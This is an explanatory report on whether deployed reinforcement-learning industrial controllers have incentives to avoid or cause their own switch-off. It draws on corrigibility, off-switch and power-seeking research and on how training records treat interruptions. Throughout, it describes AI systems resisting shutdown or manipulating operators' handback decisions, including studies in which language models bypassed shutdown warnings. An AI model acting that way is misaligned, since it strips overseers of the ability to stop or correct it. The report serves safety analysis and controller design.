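# Deployed reinforcement-learning controllers in industry and their incentives regarding shutdown

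## Industrial controllers, return and the ways a controller is switched off

An industrial controller is a device or program that reads measurements from a piece of equipment and adjusts the equipment to keep it in a desired condition, such as a tank at the right level or a server hall at the right temperature. Engineers write the rules for nearly all controllers by hand. A few controllers on real equipment learned their rules through reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself towards those that earn a higher numerical score. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what their makers intend, have argued that a system trained to maximise a score may have a reason to avoid shutdown. They can check that argument against industrial controllers already in use.

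Three deployments have enough of a public record to examine. In August 2018, Gamble and Gao announced in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind had put a system in direct control of the cooling at several unnamed Google data centres. Every five minutes, the system read thousands of sensors and sent back the cooling actions that its neural networks predicted would use the least energy within a set of safety limits.

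In experiments published in February 2022, DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center tested a controller on Lausanne's TCV tokamak, a doughnut-shaped vessel that holds hot plasma in place with magnetic fields. The controller controlled the plasma's position and shape by setting the voltages of the magnet coils.

The Japanese automation company Yokogawa (2022) reported that a learned controller had run for 35 days from 17 January 2022 at a JSR chemical plant in Japan. It controlled part of a distillation column, which separates liquids by their boiling points, by setting two valves that operators had previously worked by hand. A year later, Yokogawa (2023) announced that the plant, by then owned by ENEOS Materials, would officially adopt the controller.

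### A tank, a valve and a target level

An industrial controller might keep the water in a tank two metres deep. The tank drains through a pipe at the bottom and fills through a valve at the top, and a sensor measures the level. The controller reads the level, opens the valve a little if the water is too low or closes it a little if the water is too high, and then reads the level again. Engineers call this a feedback loop because each valve adjustment changes the level, which the controller uses to choose the next adjustment. The two-metre target is the setpoint, which a person or another program gives to the controller. The valve opening is the manipulated variable, the quantity that the controller sets directly.

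How far should the valve move? The usual rule is proportional-integral-derivative control, or PID, which adds up three terms:

valve opening = P × (error now) + I × (error accumulated so far) + D × (rate at which the error is changing)

The error is the setpoint minus the measured level, and P, I and D are numbers that an engineer tunes. Suppose the level is 1.8 metres and P is 50 percentage points per metre. The error is 0.2 metres, so the proportional term contributes 10 points of valve opening. On its own, that term tends to leave the level slightly off target. If the tank starts draining faster, the valve has to stay further open, but the proportional term shrinks to zero as the error does. The accumulated error keeps growing as long as a gap remains, so it supplies the extra opening. The derivative term reduces the valve opening when the level is already rising fast.

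PID control is widely used in industry. *PID Tuning via Desired Step Response Curve Fitting* (2025) cites a 1989 Japanese study that found it in over 90% of control loops and a 2002 US survey that found it in 97% of regulatory loops in the petrochemical, power and manufacturing industries. Those figures are old, but the paper still treats PID as the standard. According to Yokogawa, PID performs poorly when several disturbances occur at once or the target changes often, and plants then rely on people.

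Advanced process control is a general term for what engineers add when plain PID falls short. *Comparing Model-based Control Strategies for a Quadruple Tank System* (2025) uses it to cover elaborations of PID as well as model predictive control, which works differently. At each step, a model predictive controller uses a mathematical model of the process to predict how it would respond to various sequences of moves. The controller picks the best sequence that stays within the limits, carries out the first move and repeats the calculation. On the tank, it could begin closing the valve before the water reached two metres.

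Control systems in large plants are layered. In its 2023 *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*, the US standards agency NIST describes a distributed control system as a supervisory level that oversees many local controllers at one site. The supervisory level sends setpoints to the local controllers and collects their data, and the local controllers operate the valves and motors. Operators monitor the process on screens, where they can also change setpoints. The control loops run continuously, with cycle times from milliseconds to minutes.

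What happens when a learned controller stops depends a good deal on the layer at which it acts. If it only sends setpoints ("hold 2.2 metres tonight"), a PID loop underneath can keep regulating to the last one it received. A controller that sets the valve directly has no such loop, so if its output freezes, the valve stays where it was while the water keeps rising or falling until a person or another program takes over.

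Plants also have protections that do not depend on the controller being right. An interlock blocks an action unless certain conditions hold, so that a pump will not start while its outlet is shut, for example. A safety instrumented system has its own sensors, logic and valves or switches, and it brings the equipment to a safe state when a measurement crosses a preset threshold. NIST notes that plants often keep it independent of the ordinary control system, so that a failure in one does not disable the other. The tank's safety system might use a float switch near the rim to cut the inflow, whatever the controller is doing.

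### The same tank as a learning problem

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Process Control* (Spielberg, Tulsyan and colleagues, 2020) applies the terms of reinforcement learning to a plant. The controller is the agent and the plant is its environment. At each time step, the controller receives a description of the plant's condition, called the state, and outputs an action. One step later, it receives the new state and a reward, which is a single number for how well the plant is running.

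For the tank, the state is the water level and the action is a valve opening. The action space is the set of all openings the controller can choose, from shut to fully open. The engineer has to design the reward, which might be 1 for every step on which the water is within five centimetres of the target and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule that turns states into actions, and training adjusts it.

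*Aiding reinforcement learning for set point control* (2023) describes a similar setup on a laboratory rig with one tank above another. The controller sets a pump's voltage every two seconds to hold the level in the lower tank. Unlike the simulated tanks, the real ones could overflow, and their sensors gave noisy voltages instead of true levels.

Training does not try to maximise the next reward alone. It tries to maximise the return, the sum (or sometimes the average) of the rewards over some stretch of the future. Spielberg and colleagues define it with a discount factor, a number γ between 0 and 1 by which each further step into the future multiplies a reward:

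return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the present step, r₁ the reward for the next, and so on. With γ = 0, only the present reward counts. With two-second steps and γ = 0.9, a reward one minute (30 steps) ahead keeps about 4% of its weight. With γ = 0.99, the same reward keeps 74%, and the weight falls to about 5% only at ten minutes ahead. The horizon is how far ahead rewards still count. Discounting reduces their weight gradually, but an engineer can instead set a fixed cut-off and count, for example, exactly 300 steps.

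Control engineers often formulate the same problem as minimising cost instead of maximising reward. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) formulates it this way, with a policy that minimises a sum of costs, such as distance from the setpoint or energy used. A cost is a reward with its sign reversed, so the two formulations are mathematically equivalent.

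The value function gives the expected return from a given state if the controller follows a given policy from there on. If the tank stays on target forever and earns 1 at each step, its value is 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. The value of a state equals the reward now plus γ times the value of the next state (in the second case, 100 = 1 + 0.99 × 100). Many learning methods use this recursion to improve the estimate of one state's value from the estimate for the next state, before all the later rewards are known.

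Some tasks, such as making a batch of chemicals, have a natural end. Bloor and colleagues treat batch control as a problem with a finite horizon, in which the quality and yield at the end are what count. The tank has no natural end, but an engineer can still divide training into episodes, separate runs of perhaps ten simulated minutes, each followed by a reset. In the convention that Spielberg and colleagues use, an episode ends in a terminal state that leads only back to itself and gives a reward of 0 from then on. Giving the end state a value of zero is harmless for a finished batch, but for a tank that would have gone on holding water, it assumes that running the tank any longer would have had no value.

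Learned controllers differ in how much of the existing control system they replace. In *Recent Advances in Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Process Control*, Devarakonda, Sun and colleagues (2025) separate research on tuning existing controllers from research on policies that control the process directly. On the tank, a learned tuner would adjust P, I and D and leave the valve to the PID loop. In *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes* (2024), Bloor and colleagues describe an intermediate approach from earlier work, in which the policy itself has the form of a PID controller and can run on a plant's existing hardware. They also describe policies that choose setpoints for economic reasons, one layer up in the control system. The JSR controller was at the opposite extreme from a tuner, since it set the valves directly.

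### Where the experience comes from

A policy can learn in a simulator, from plant records or on the running plant, and many projects combine these. For the JSR column, Yokogawa built a model of the plant from its design information and trained the algorithm on it. The engineers then compared the result with past and live operating data, and asked veteran operators whether the controller's instructions made sense. Yokogawa's later account, *"A world's first" is now routine*, reports that operators at this stage typed the controller's suggested valve settings into the control system by hand, before anyone connected the controller directly.

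Records are the logs that equipment produces while a person or an older controller runs it. They are easy to collect and describe the real plant, but they show only the results of the actions taken. Google's cooling system drew on broadly this kind of data. Gamble and Gao show that its training examples grew from roughly 12 million in September 2017 to more than 80 million by July 2018, a period when the system itself was in control much of the time.

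The most adaptive controllers keep changing their policy while they run the process. Spielberg and colleagues propose such a controller, though they demonstrate it in simulations. Bloor and colleagues describe an intermediate design that trains a policy at length on an approximate model, then continues training it on the true process to correct for the model's errors.

If a policy keeps learning from plant data, operators' interventions, including shutdowns, can affect its next round of training. Nothing operators do at the plant can change a policy that engineers trained in a simulator and then froze.

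### Five events that people call switching off

The first way is an operator's handback, in which a person ends the learned controller's turn and control returns to a fallback controller (the conventional rules that run the equipment when the learned controller does not) or to human hands. Putting the learned controller in charge is called the handover. Gamble and Gao write that operators at Google's data centres could leave AI control at any time, and the on-site rules and heuristics then took over. Staff at the JSR plant told Yokogawa that they could "simply stop the AI and go back to normal DCS (distributed control system) operation". Normal operation presumably meant that an operator set the two valves again, since neither the DCS nor advanced process control had managed to automate them. One employee recalled that operators phoned several times during the 35 days to ask whether it was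 all right to stop the AI, which was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of.

Operators were switching off controllers long before machine learning. Yokogawa says experienced staff at many companies' plants halt ordinary PID or advanced control when, for instance, rain suddenly changes the air temperature.

A monitoring program triggers an automatic handback without anyone having to act at that moment, typically because a measurement or one of the controller's own outputs has crossed a limit. Google's system had such a failover, which moved the cooling to what Gamble and Gao call a neutral state if the AI broke a safety constraint, and smoothed the transfer so that the equipment did not jolt. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) recommends that operators set thresholds for defaulting back to non-AI systems, and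 write the steps for bypassing or replacing an AI system into their safety and incident procedures. The US cybersecurity agency wrote this voluntary guidance with counterparts in six other countries. After either sort of handback, the process keeps running under the control of something other than the learned policy.

In an emergency shutdown, the process stops too. A safety instrumented system trips, or a person presses the emergency button, and the equipment goes to a safe state, with the inflow cut and the heat off. Whether or not the learned controller caused the trouble, neither it nor the fallback controller has anything to regulate until people restart the plant.

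A scheduled end is set by a clock or a calendar, as when a tokamak discharge runs its planned course, a batch finishes, or a plant closes for maintenance. The JSR column had a scheduled stop after its 35-day run, and the test resumed when the plant restarted. NIST observes that operators of continuous processes must often plan outages days or weeks ahead, which makes these stops very predictable. Often nothing runs until the same controller starts again. Training runs in a simulator usually have scheduled ends too, at a step the engineers chose, so this is the kind of stop a policy is most likely to have met in training.

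Engineers retire a model by replacing its trained policy with another, perhaps with the same reward, sensors and valves. If the replacement performs poorly, they can bring the old one back, and staff at the JSR plant said they would do this if a new model then in preparation disappointed. Outsiders cannot always tell easily whether a model has been retired. Yokogawa says in one account that a new version of the column's model began work in April 2022, after the maintenance shutdown, while its 2023 announcement says that the same model could remain in use after modifications to the plant. A policy that an operator switches off may be running again within an hour, whereas a retired policy takes no further actions at that plant unless somebody reinstates it. Its successor may still be trained on the same reward.

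## When a return-maximising controller has a reason to avoid being switched off

Papers on whether a machine might resist being switched off usually trace the idea to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain tendencies, including self-protection, unless their designers explicitly counteracted them. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk Omohundro gave on the paper in March 2008, uses the example of a chess-playing robot. A robot that is off plays no more chess, so any action that lets people turn it off rates very low by the robot's own measure, and Omohundro expected it to act strongly to prevent that. The argument does not assume that the robot has a survival instinct. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reduced it to a single conditional about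 chess.

The talk assumes a system that can predict the effects of its actions and takes whichever are most likely to achieve its goal. An ordinary chess program fits only part of this description. It looks many moves ahead, but it considers only chess moves, none of which can affect its power supply.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that the argument confuses the claim that staying on would help a system reach its goal with the claim that the system will therefore try to stay on. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank for it, because fairness and other people's welfare matter to Thorstad too. An agent with several goals may likewise have reasons to accept shutdown. The objection is weaker for an industrial controller, because its engineers have already combined everything it should weigh into a single reward.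 Unless they gave some weight to accepting shutdown, nothing in the return counts against avoiding shutdown.

### A shutdown button with a payoff

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) presents a small model of the problem in which an agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The agent is scored on how well it does its task if the button is not pressed, and receives a fixed payoff for shutting down if it is. Suppose one possible first action does the task slightly worse but makes a press less likely, perhaps by blocking the button. The paper proves that this action has the higher expected score whenever the payoff for shutting down is below a certain threshold.

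If the payoff for shutdown is too high, the agent does better by getting itself shut down, and it might behave badly on purpose so that the programmers press the button. The designers can make the agent indifferent by setting the payoff equal to the best score it could get if nobody presses the button.

The model assumes an agent that maximises expected score and estimates how each action changes the chance that someone will press its shutdown button. Soares and colleagues write that simple agents are easy to program to shut down when the button is pressed. They think problems arise only when an agent has enough autonomy and general intelligence to consider options such as disabling the shutdown code or manipulating the programmers.

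Elliott Thornley proved a more general result in 2024, which *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes and criticises. The agent in this result can prevent the shutdown button from being pressed, leave it alone or press it. Under six conditions, including that the agent does not care about interfering with the button as such, it reliably prevents the press if it prefers the outcome it expects when the button stays unpressed. Thorstad replies that people can ask an agent to shut down, and that the request is evidence that continuing would turn out badly, so an agent that would otherwise prefer to continue may comply. This reply works only for agents that can take in a request and treat it as evidence, which a policy whose only inputs are temperatures and flow rates cannot do.

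### A robot that is unsure what people want

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, looked for an agent that would do better by leaving its off switch alone. In their model, a robot is considering an action but doesn't know how much the action is worth to a human. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or tell the human its plan and wait, which lets the human switch it off. A rational human lets the robot go ahead only if the action is worth more than 0.

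Suppose the robot believes the plan has a 60% chance of being worth +10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 2. Waiting has an expected value of 6, because the human stops the plan if it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

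If the human instead presses the switch at random 40% of the time, whatever the plan is worth, waiting has an expected worth of 1.2 (60% of 2), so the robot does better to bypass the switch. The same holds for any agent that treats the human as an ordinary, random part of its environment, including a standard reinforcement-learning controller. Its reward function is fixed, and an operator's decision to switch it off gives it no new information about what the reward should have been.

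The result therefore requires a robot that maximises the human's utility but is uncertain what that utility is, and a human with fairly good judgement. As a counterexample, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the analysis to arbitrary robot beliefs and patterns of human error, and found that five statistics determine the robot's choice. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) considers robots and humans who can each know things the other does not, and finds that even robots assisting perfectly rational humans sometimes avoid shutdown.

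The main reply is that the robot's own program may contain mistakes. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which one system in ten has a sign error in its reward function, so that it rates an outcome worth −50 as worth +54. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game.) The faulty system is uncertain in the way its designers intended, but about the wrong quantities, and it ignores an instruction to shut down. The −50 outcome occurs 5% of the time, which lowers the expected result by 2.5. Since the human can never gain more than 2, the expected result is negative whatever strategy the human uses.

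Carey then hard-codes the system to shut down on instruction, whatever its reward function, and the human's expected result becomes positive again, at 0.9. The human still expects a loss if the system can avoid the states in which the button works. Making the system indifferent to shutdown does not reliably help either, because in Carey's example even a trivial reward for going around the button is enough to make the system do so.

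An operator taking back control of a plant is closest to a hard-coded shutdown, because it does not depend on the learned policy's output. The controller could still act in ways that make the operator less likely to take back control.

### Counting reward functions

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, kept the environment fixed and asked how many reward functions would favour avoiding shutdown. In a simplified case, suppose a machine can settle permanently into one of three conditions (off, idle or running), and someone assigns them rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order. Off receives the 3 in only two of the six possible orders. In the other four, the policy with the highest average reward ends up idle or running. With a thousand conditions besides off, off would have the highest reward in one of every 1,001 orders.

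Turner and colleagues proved general theorems of this kind for environments that represent shutdown as a terminal state, which the agent can never leave. Their example is the video game Pac-Man. If the rules of movement stay the same but other reward functions replace the usual score, most of those functions still make it optimal not to die immediately, because a living player can reach many more final situations.

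The theorem about shutdown applies to policies that are optimal for average reward over an unlimited future, in fully observable environments with finitely many states. Turner and colleagues note that learned policies are rarely optimal in complex environments, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function instead of an arbitrary one.

Thorstad's main reply is that an agent maximises the reward function it has, so its behaviour under a reshuffled version is little evidence of what it will do. Thorstad also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same state-counting argument implies that most reward functions favour going there. So either engineers can remove the danger by adding a Dreamland, or counting states is a poor guide to what agents do. *Will artificial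 agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in the idea that agents tend towards power, but concedes that this tendency predicts nothing in the many situations where no useful notion of power ranks the options.

For a deployed controller, counting reward functions is mostly unnecessary, because engineers chose one and can examine it. A handback is also not much like a terminal state, since the learned controller may resume control the same day.

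### A condition that can be checked

With a known reward, it is enough to compare two actions. Let a be the action the controller would ordinarily take. Action b costs c more in return than a, but lowers the probability of switch-off k steps later from p_a to p_b. Write V_on for the expected return from that step onwards if the learned controller is still running, V_off for the same quantity if it is not, and R for the return that action a earns before then. With discount factor γ, the two expected returns are:

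return from a = R + γᵏ × [(1 − p_a) × V_on + p_a × V_off]

return from b = R − c + γᵏ × [(1 − p_b) × V_on + p_b × V_off]

Subtracting the first line from the second shows that b has the higher return exactly when

γᵏ × (p_a − p_b) × (V_on − V_off) > c

The controller "prefers" b only in the sense that this inequality holds. The inequality is close to the one in the proof by Soares and colleagues, with discounting added. They subtract the penalty only when nobody presses the button, whereas here the controller incurs it before anyone decides whether to press it.

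In the earlier water tank example, the controller earns a reward of 1 for each two-second step on target. At a discount factor of 0.99, a learned controller that always stays on target has a value of 100. If the fallback controller is on target nine steps in ten, its value is 90, so the gap is 10. If action b lowers the chance of switch-off by 0.2 and the switch-off is ten steps (20 seconds) ahead, the left-hand side is 0.904 × 0.2 × 10, or about 1.81. The controller would give up nearly two on-target steps for that reduction. If the switch-off is 500 steps (almost 17 minutes) ahead, the left-hand side is about 0.013, so almost any loss of reward from taking b would outweigh it.

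The gap depends on what the return includes after switch-off. If later rewards stop counting, V_off is 0, the gap is 100 instead of 10, and the figure at ten steps rises to about 18. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) models shutdown this way, as a state in which every later reward is 0. Marking interruptions as terminations rather than truncations in the training records can have the same effect on a real controller. If rewards keep counting and the fallback controller does just as well, the gap is zero, and the return favours b only if b is better for the task anyway. If the fallback does better, the gap is negative and the return favours actions that make switch-off more likely.

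A short interruption also matters less than a permanent one. If operators take over the tank for one minute and hand it back in the same condition, the gap shrinks from 10 to about 2.6, and the figure at ten steps falls to 0.47.

Lowering the discount factor weakens the incentive by reducing both the weight on step k and the value of everything after it. At 0.9, the gap between the tank's two controllers is only 1, and the figure at ten steps is about 0.07. If the return instead has a fixed cut-off, counting exactly 300 steps without discounting, a permanent switch-off at step 10 affects the remaining 290 steps and b is worth up to 5.8, while a switch-off at step 300 or later does not affect the return.

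The inequality covers one possible switch-off and assumes that the two actions leave the equipment in equally good condition by step k. An action with a lasting effect on the operators or an alarm could lower the chance of switch-off at many later steps, and its benefits would add up.

### Four questions to put to a controller

The inequality gives a controller no reason to avoid switch-off if the answer to any of these questions is no:

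1. Was switch-off present in training, or in the model that the controller uses to make predictions?
2. Could any available action change the probability of switch-off?
3. Did the return differ after switch-off?
4. Did that difference fall inside the horizon?

A controller can influence the probability of switch-off without access to the switch. At the JSR plant, operators would probably have phoned less often about stopping the AI if its valve movements had been more familiar. At most plants, then, some available action probably affects the chance of a handback, and whether the controller has a reason to avoid being switched off depends on the other three questions.

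In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) give a formal test that answers part of this question. They draw a decision problem as a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, with nodes for the agent's decision and its utility (here, the controller's return). The test keeps the agent's actual decision but lets the off switch respond as it would have to some other decision. If this changes the expected utility under every optimal policy, the agent has what they call an instrumental control incentive on the switch. They proved that a diagram allows such an incentive if and only if a path of arrows leads from the decision through the switch to the utility.

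One example is a program that recommends posts and earns utility from clicks. The posts can change a user's opinions, which affect later clicks, so the program may gain by changing opinions. The proposed remedy is to reward the program for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions, so that changing those opinions no longer affects its utility. The equivalent for an industrial controller would be a return that is the same whether or not anyone switches the controller off.

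On such a diagram, the arrow from decision to switch corresponds to the question about available actions, and the arrow from switch to utility corresponds to the question about the return. A fixed cut-off removes the second arrow for any switch-off that comes after it. Discounting only makes the effect smaller, which the diagram cannot show. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not measure the strength of an incentive, so the inequality is needed to measure it.

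How a controller was trained determines which causal influence diagram to draw. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) point out in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* that different algorithms and training methods can lead to different diagrams. If nobody switched the controller off in the simulator, the diagram of its training doesn't include an off switch, although the diagram of the plant does.

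The test also helps prevent mistaking good control for an incentive to avoid shutdown. A controller that keeps a tank steady will probably face fewer handbacks than one that lets it overflow. If handbacks do not affect its return, the difference is a side effect of good control.

Very simple agents can meet all four conditions. Thorstad describes experiments by Cullen and colleagues (2026) in which agents collect coins on a small grid and can step on a button that makes the game longer. In one example, where the game lasts two steps and the button adds three, ordinary reinforcement-learning agents often learn to press the button and collect more coins. They encountered the button in training, could reach it, and earned more within the period that counted. Soares and colleagues tie the problem to general intelligence, which therefore seems too strict a requirement, at least when training includes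 a way to postpone the end.

Cullen and colleagues also trained agents to have no preference between longer and shorter games. These agents chose at random between game lengths and collected as many coins as each length allowed. Thorstad objects that the agents give up coins whenever a longer game would have been better, and that this loss can grow without limit.

### Calculating return at run time, or only in training

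Some controllers calculate a predicted return, or something like it, while they run. A model predictive controller does this when it compares sequences of moves, and a learned controller can do it by scoring candidate actions with a neural network. If the predictions included the chance of switch-off and the rewards afterwards, the controller would in effect evaluate the inequality at every step, and a new estimate of that chance could change its next action. A longer or faster search will not account for switch-off if the predictions omit it.

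Other controllers run a trained policy without calculating any return at the plant. Return was used earlier, in training, to adjust the policy towards actions that had led to more of it. For such a policy, the question is whether actions that made switch-off less likely earned more return during training. This can happen without anyone intending it. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), a policy learned to avoid an expert's emergency stops only because they ended the episode.

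The learning method also matters. Q-learning estimates the value of each action by assuming that the agent will take the best available action at every later step. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) observes that such agents in effect ignore the possibility that someone will later change their policy.

Even when the inequality holds in training, the policy may not reflect it. Training uses limited experience and tries only some of the possible actions, so noise can hide a small advantage. Suppose ordinary disturbances give the tank's return a standard deviation of 1 between runs. Someone comparing the two actions by trial alone would need about 11,600 trials of each before the 0.013 advantage at 500 steps even equalled its standard error. Methods that learn value functions can need fewer trials, but their estimates have errors that may easily exceed 0.013. The 1.81 advantage at ten steps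 would be much easier to detect.

A policy is not safe just because it is suboptimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) showed that the tendency to keep options open does not depend on optimal or even nearly optimal behaviour. It is enough for the decision-making process to be retargetable, which roughly means that changing its objective can redirect it towards many different outcomes.

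Training may also produce a policy that pursues something other than the reward. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) gives the example of CoinRun, a game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. The agent's experience therefore fitted both "reach the coin" and "reach the end" as goals. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

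Krakovna and Kramar assume that training gives the agent a goal drawn at random from those that fit the training data. They then consider a new situation where the agent can shut down or carry on. If carrying on gives access to n states that the agent can visit repeatedly, and the discount factor is high enough, at least n out of every n + 1 such goals favour avoiding shutdown. So a policy could, in principle, avoid being switched off even if shutdown never occurred in training.

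Thorstad finds the random choice of goals implausible, because training on some situations shapes behaviour in similar new ones. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. The proof also requires that no state from training be reachable from the new situation. This requirement fits an ordinary handback poorly, because the equipment usually stays within its normal range afterwards.

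Thorstad reviews some evidence that language models resist shutdown. Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models still got through to later problems in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply with shutdown cut this to 2% or less in two of them, but only to 72% in the third. In a follow-up by researchers at Google DeepMind, three leading models stopped resisting altogether once the instructions explained how to shut down. All these models read a warning during a task, and a controller that receives only sensor readings has no comparable way to learn that a shutdown is coming.

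## How training records count an interruption

The gap between V_on and V_off depends partly on the plant and partly on how the training records count an interruption. Two teams could log the same handback on the same equipment differently, giving one controller an incentive to avoid switch-off and the other an incentive to cause it.

A training record is usually a table with one row per time step. Each row holds the state, the action, the reward, the next state and a flag for whether the run ended there. From each row, a method that learns a value function computes a target, the number towards which it moves its estimate for that state. On an ordinary row:

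target = r + γ × V(next state)

This is the water tank's recursion again, with r for the reward and V for the current estimate. On a row with a terminal flag, the estimate drops out:

target = r

When engineers treat the end of a run as termination, they set the termination flag, and the method counts future reward as zero. If they treat it as truncation, they assume the rewards would have continued but are missing from the record. They leave the flag off, and the method uses its own estimate of future reward from the last state, which researchers call bootstrapping.

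### Time limits that look like endings

Simulated training runs commonly have a time limit, and it is easy to set the terminal flag there without thinking. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues argued in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) that the right treatment depends on the task. If the task itself ends at a deadline, termination is correct, and the controller needs the remaining time as an input. When engineers cut runs short only to give the controller more varied experience, the training target should still include the estimated value of the next state. Pardo and colleagues call omitting it a common mistake.

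One of their tests used a small grid with two goals, worth 50 and 20, a penalty of 1 for every move, and a limit of three steps per run. A learner that had no clock and treated the time limit as a real ending always headed for the nearest goal, even when it could not get there in time. A learner with a clock stayed put when it had too few steps left to reach a goal. A learner that bootstrapped at the time limit learned the best policy for unlimited time, which was to head for the goal worth 50.

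The way training handled time limits changed the gait of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward by moving forward. When the robot had a clock and a hard deadline of 300 steps, it learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out, because a fall after the deadline did not reduce its reward. When it was trained in runs of only 200 steps but with bootstrapping at the cut, it learned to hop for at least a million steps, about two hours. A cooling controller with a clock and a hard deadline might let a server hall warm up in the last few minutes.

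A wrong flag also distorts the value estimates. In the tank example, staying on target forever at a discount factor of 0.99 has a value of 100. Suppose training runs last ten simulated minutes, or 300 steps, and the program flags the last row of each as terminal. A controller without a clock cannot distinguish that row from the other 299, so its estimate settles at about 75. This error alone gives the controller no reason to seek or avoid the end of a run, because its actions cannot change the time limit. But its actions can affect whether an operator takes over, and in that case the same error can create an incentive to seek or avoid the takeover.

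Engineers have practical reasons to set the flag correctly. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), bootstrapping at time-outs raised the total reward of simulated legged robots by roughly 10% to 20%. But *Learning to Locomote* (2020) notes that researchers often overlook this choice or don't document it, so a published description of a controller may not show how its training treated the end of a run.

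Pardo and colleagues extend their advice to any early ending that the environment did not cause. An ordinary handback qualifies, because cooling or distillation continues under the fallback controller. An emergency shutdown is harder to classify. If the controller overheated the equipment and tripped a safety system, the lost production is a consequence of its actions, and bootstrapping as though the plant had kept running would hide that loss.

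### One handback, several returns

In an invented example, a cooling plant's controller makes a decision every five minutes. The reward for each step is minus the energy used, in kilowatt-hours, and the return is the undiscounted sum over three steps. The learned controller draws 900 kW, or 75 kWh per step. The fallback controller is less efficient and draws 1,000 kW, or 83.3 kWh per step. If nobody intervenes, the return is −225. In another run, an operator hands control to the fallback after the first step, and the return depends on how the engineers count the remaining two steps.

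| Treatment of the two steps after the handback | Result for the interrupted run | Compared with an uninterrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| Termination, with a value of zero | −75 | 150 better |
| Count the fallback's energy | −241.7 | 16.7 worse |
| Truncation, with an accurate estimate of what the learned controller would have used | −225 | No difference |
| Drop the interrupted run from the data | No return | No difference |
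| Average the power over the observed steps only | 900 kW | No difference |
| Termination with a penalty P | −75 − P | Worse only if P exceeds 150 |

Recording a switch-off as termination makes it look better than it is, because the return then counts no energy use after that point, and zero energy use earns the highest possible reward. The real plant still draws 1,000 kW after the handback. When the engineers count that energy, the controller has a small incentive to avoid switch-off, equal to the extra energy the fallback uses.

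These differences can be substituted into the inequality. If the fallback's energy counts, an action that makes a handback 30 percentage points less likely is worth 5 kWh (0.3 × 16.7), so the controller would take it even if it wasted up to that much energy in the first step. Under termination, an action that makes a handback 30 points *more* likely is worth 45 kWh. The controller could then draw 1,440 kW instead of 900 kW in the first step and break even, if the waste alarmed the operators enough to raise the chance of a handback by that much.

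Whether termination scores better or worse than an uninterrupted run depends on where the engineers set the reward's zero point. Suppose they add 100 to the reward at every step, so that it measures energy saved against a budget of 100 kWh. An uninterrupted run now scores 75 and a run that terminates after one step scores 25, which makes switch-off 50 worse. If they also count the energy the fallback uses after switch-off, the interrupted run scores 58.3, which is 16.7 worse, the same gap as before they added the constant. Adding a constant doesn't affect the comparison when every run has the same number of counted steps, but it can change the result when a handback removes some of them.

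Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proved a general version of this for an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment works. They showed that, for a value-maximising agent, the end of all interaction is equivalent to a permanent state with zero reward. If rewards are never negative and some other action has a positive value, the agent avoids any action that is certain to end the interaction. If rewards are always negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. The agent doesn't need to represent its own ending to behave this way. The water tank controller, with its reward of 1 per step on target, is an example of the first case, and any controller trained on energy costs is an example of the second.

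A penalty on termination can reverse the sign again, but its size is hard to choose. In the example, a penalty of 150 makes the controller indifferent between switch-off and carrying on, and a penalty of 200 makes switch-off 50 worse. With a horizon of an hour (twelve steps), the break-even penalty rises to 825, and at a real plant it would also vary with the weather and the load. DeepMind's tokamak controller was trained with a termination penalty. Some methods build the whole reward from human takeovers. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, for example, uses a reward of −1 for each emergency stop. This report covers both approaches later.

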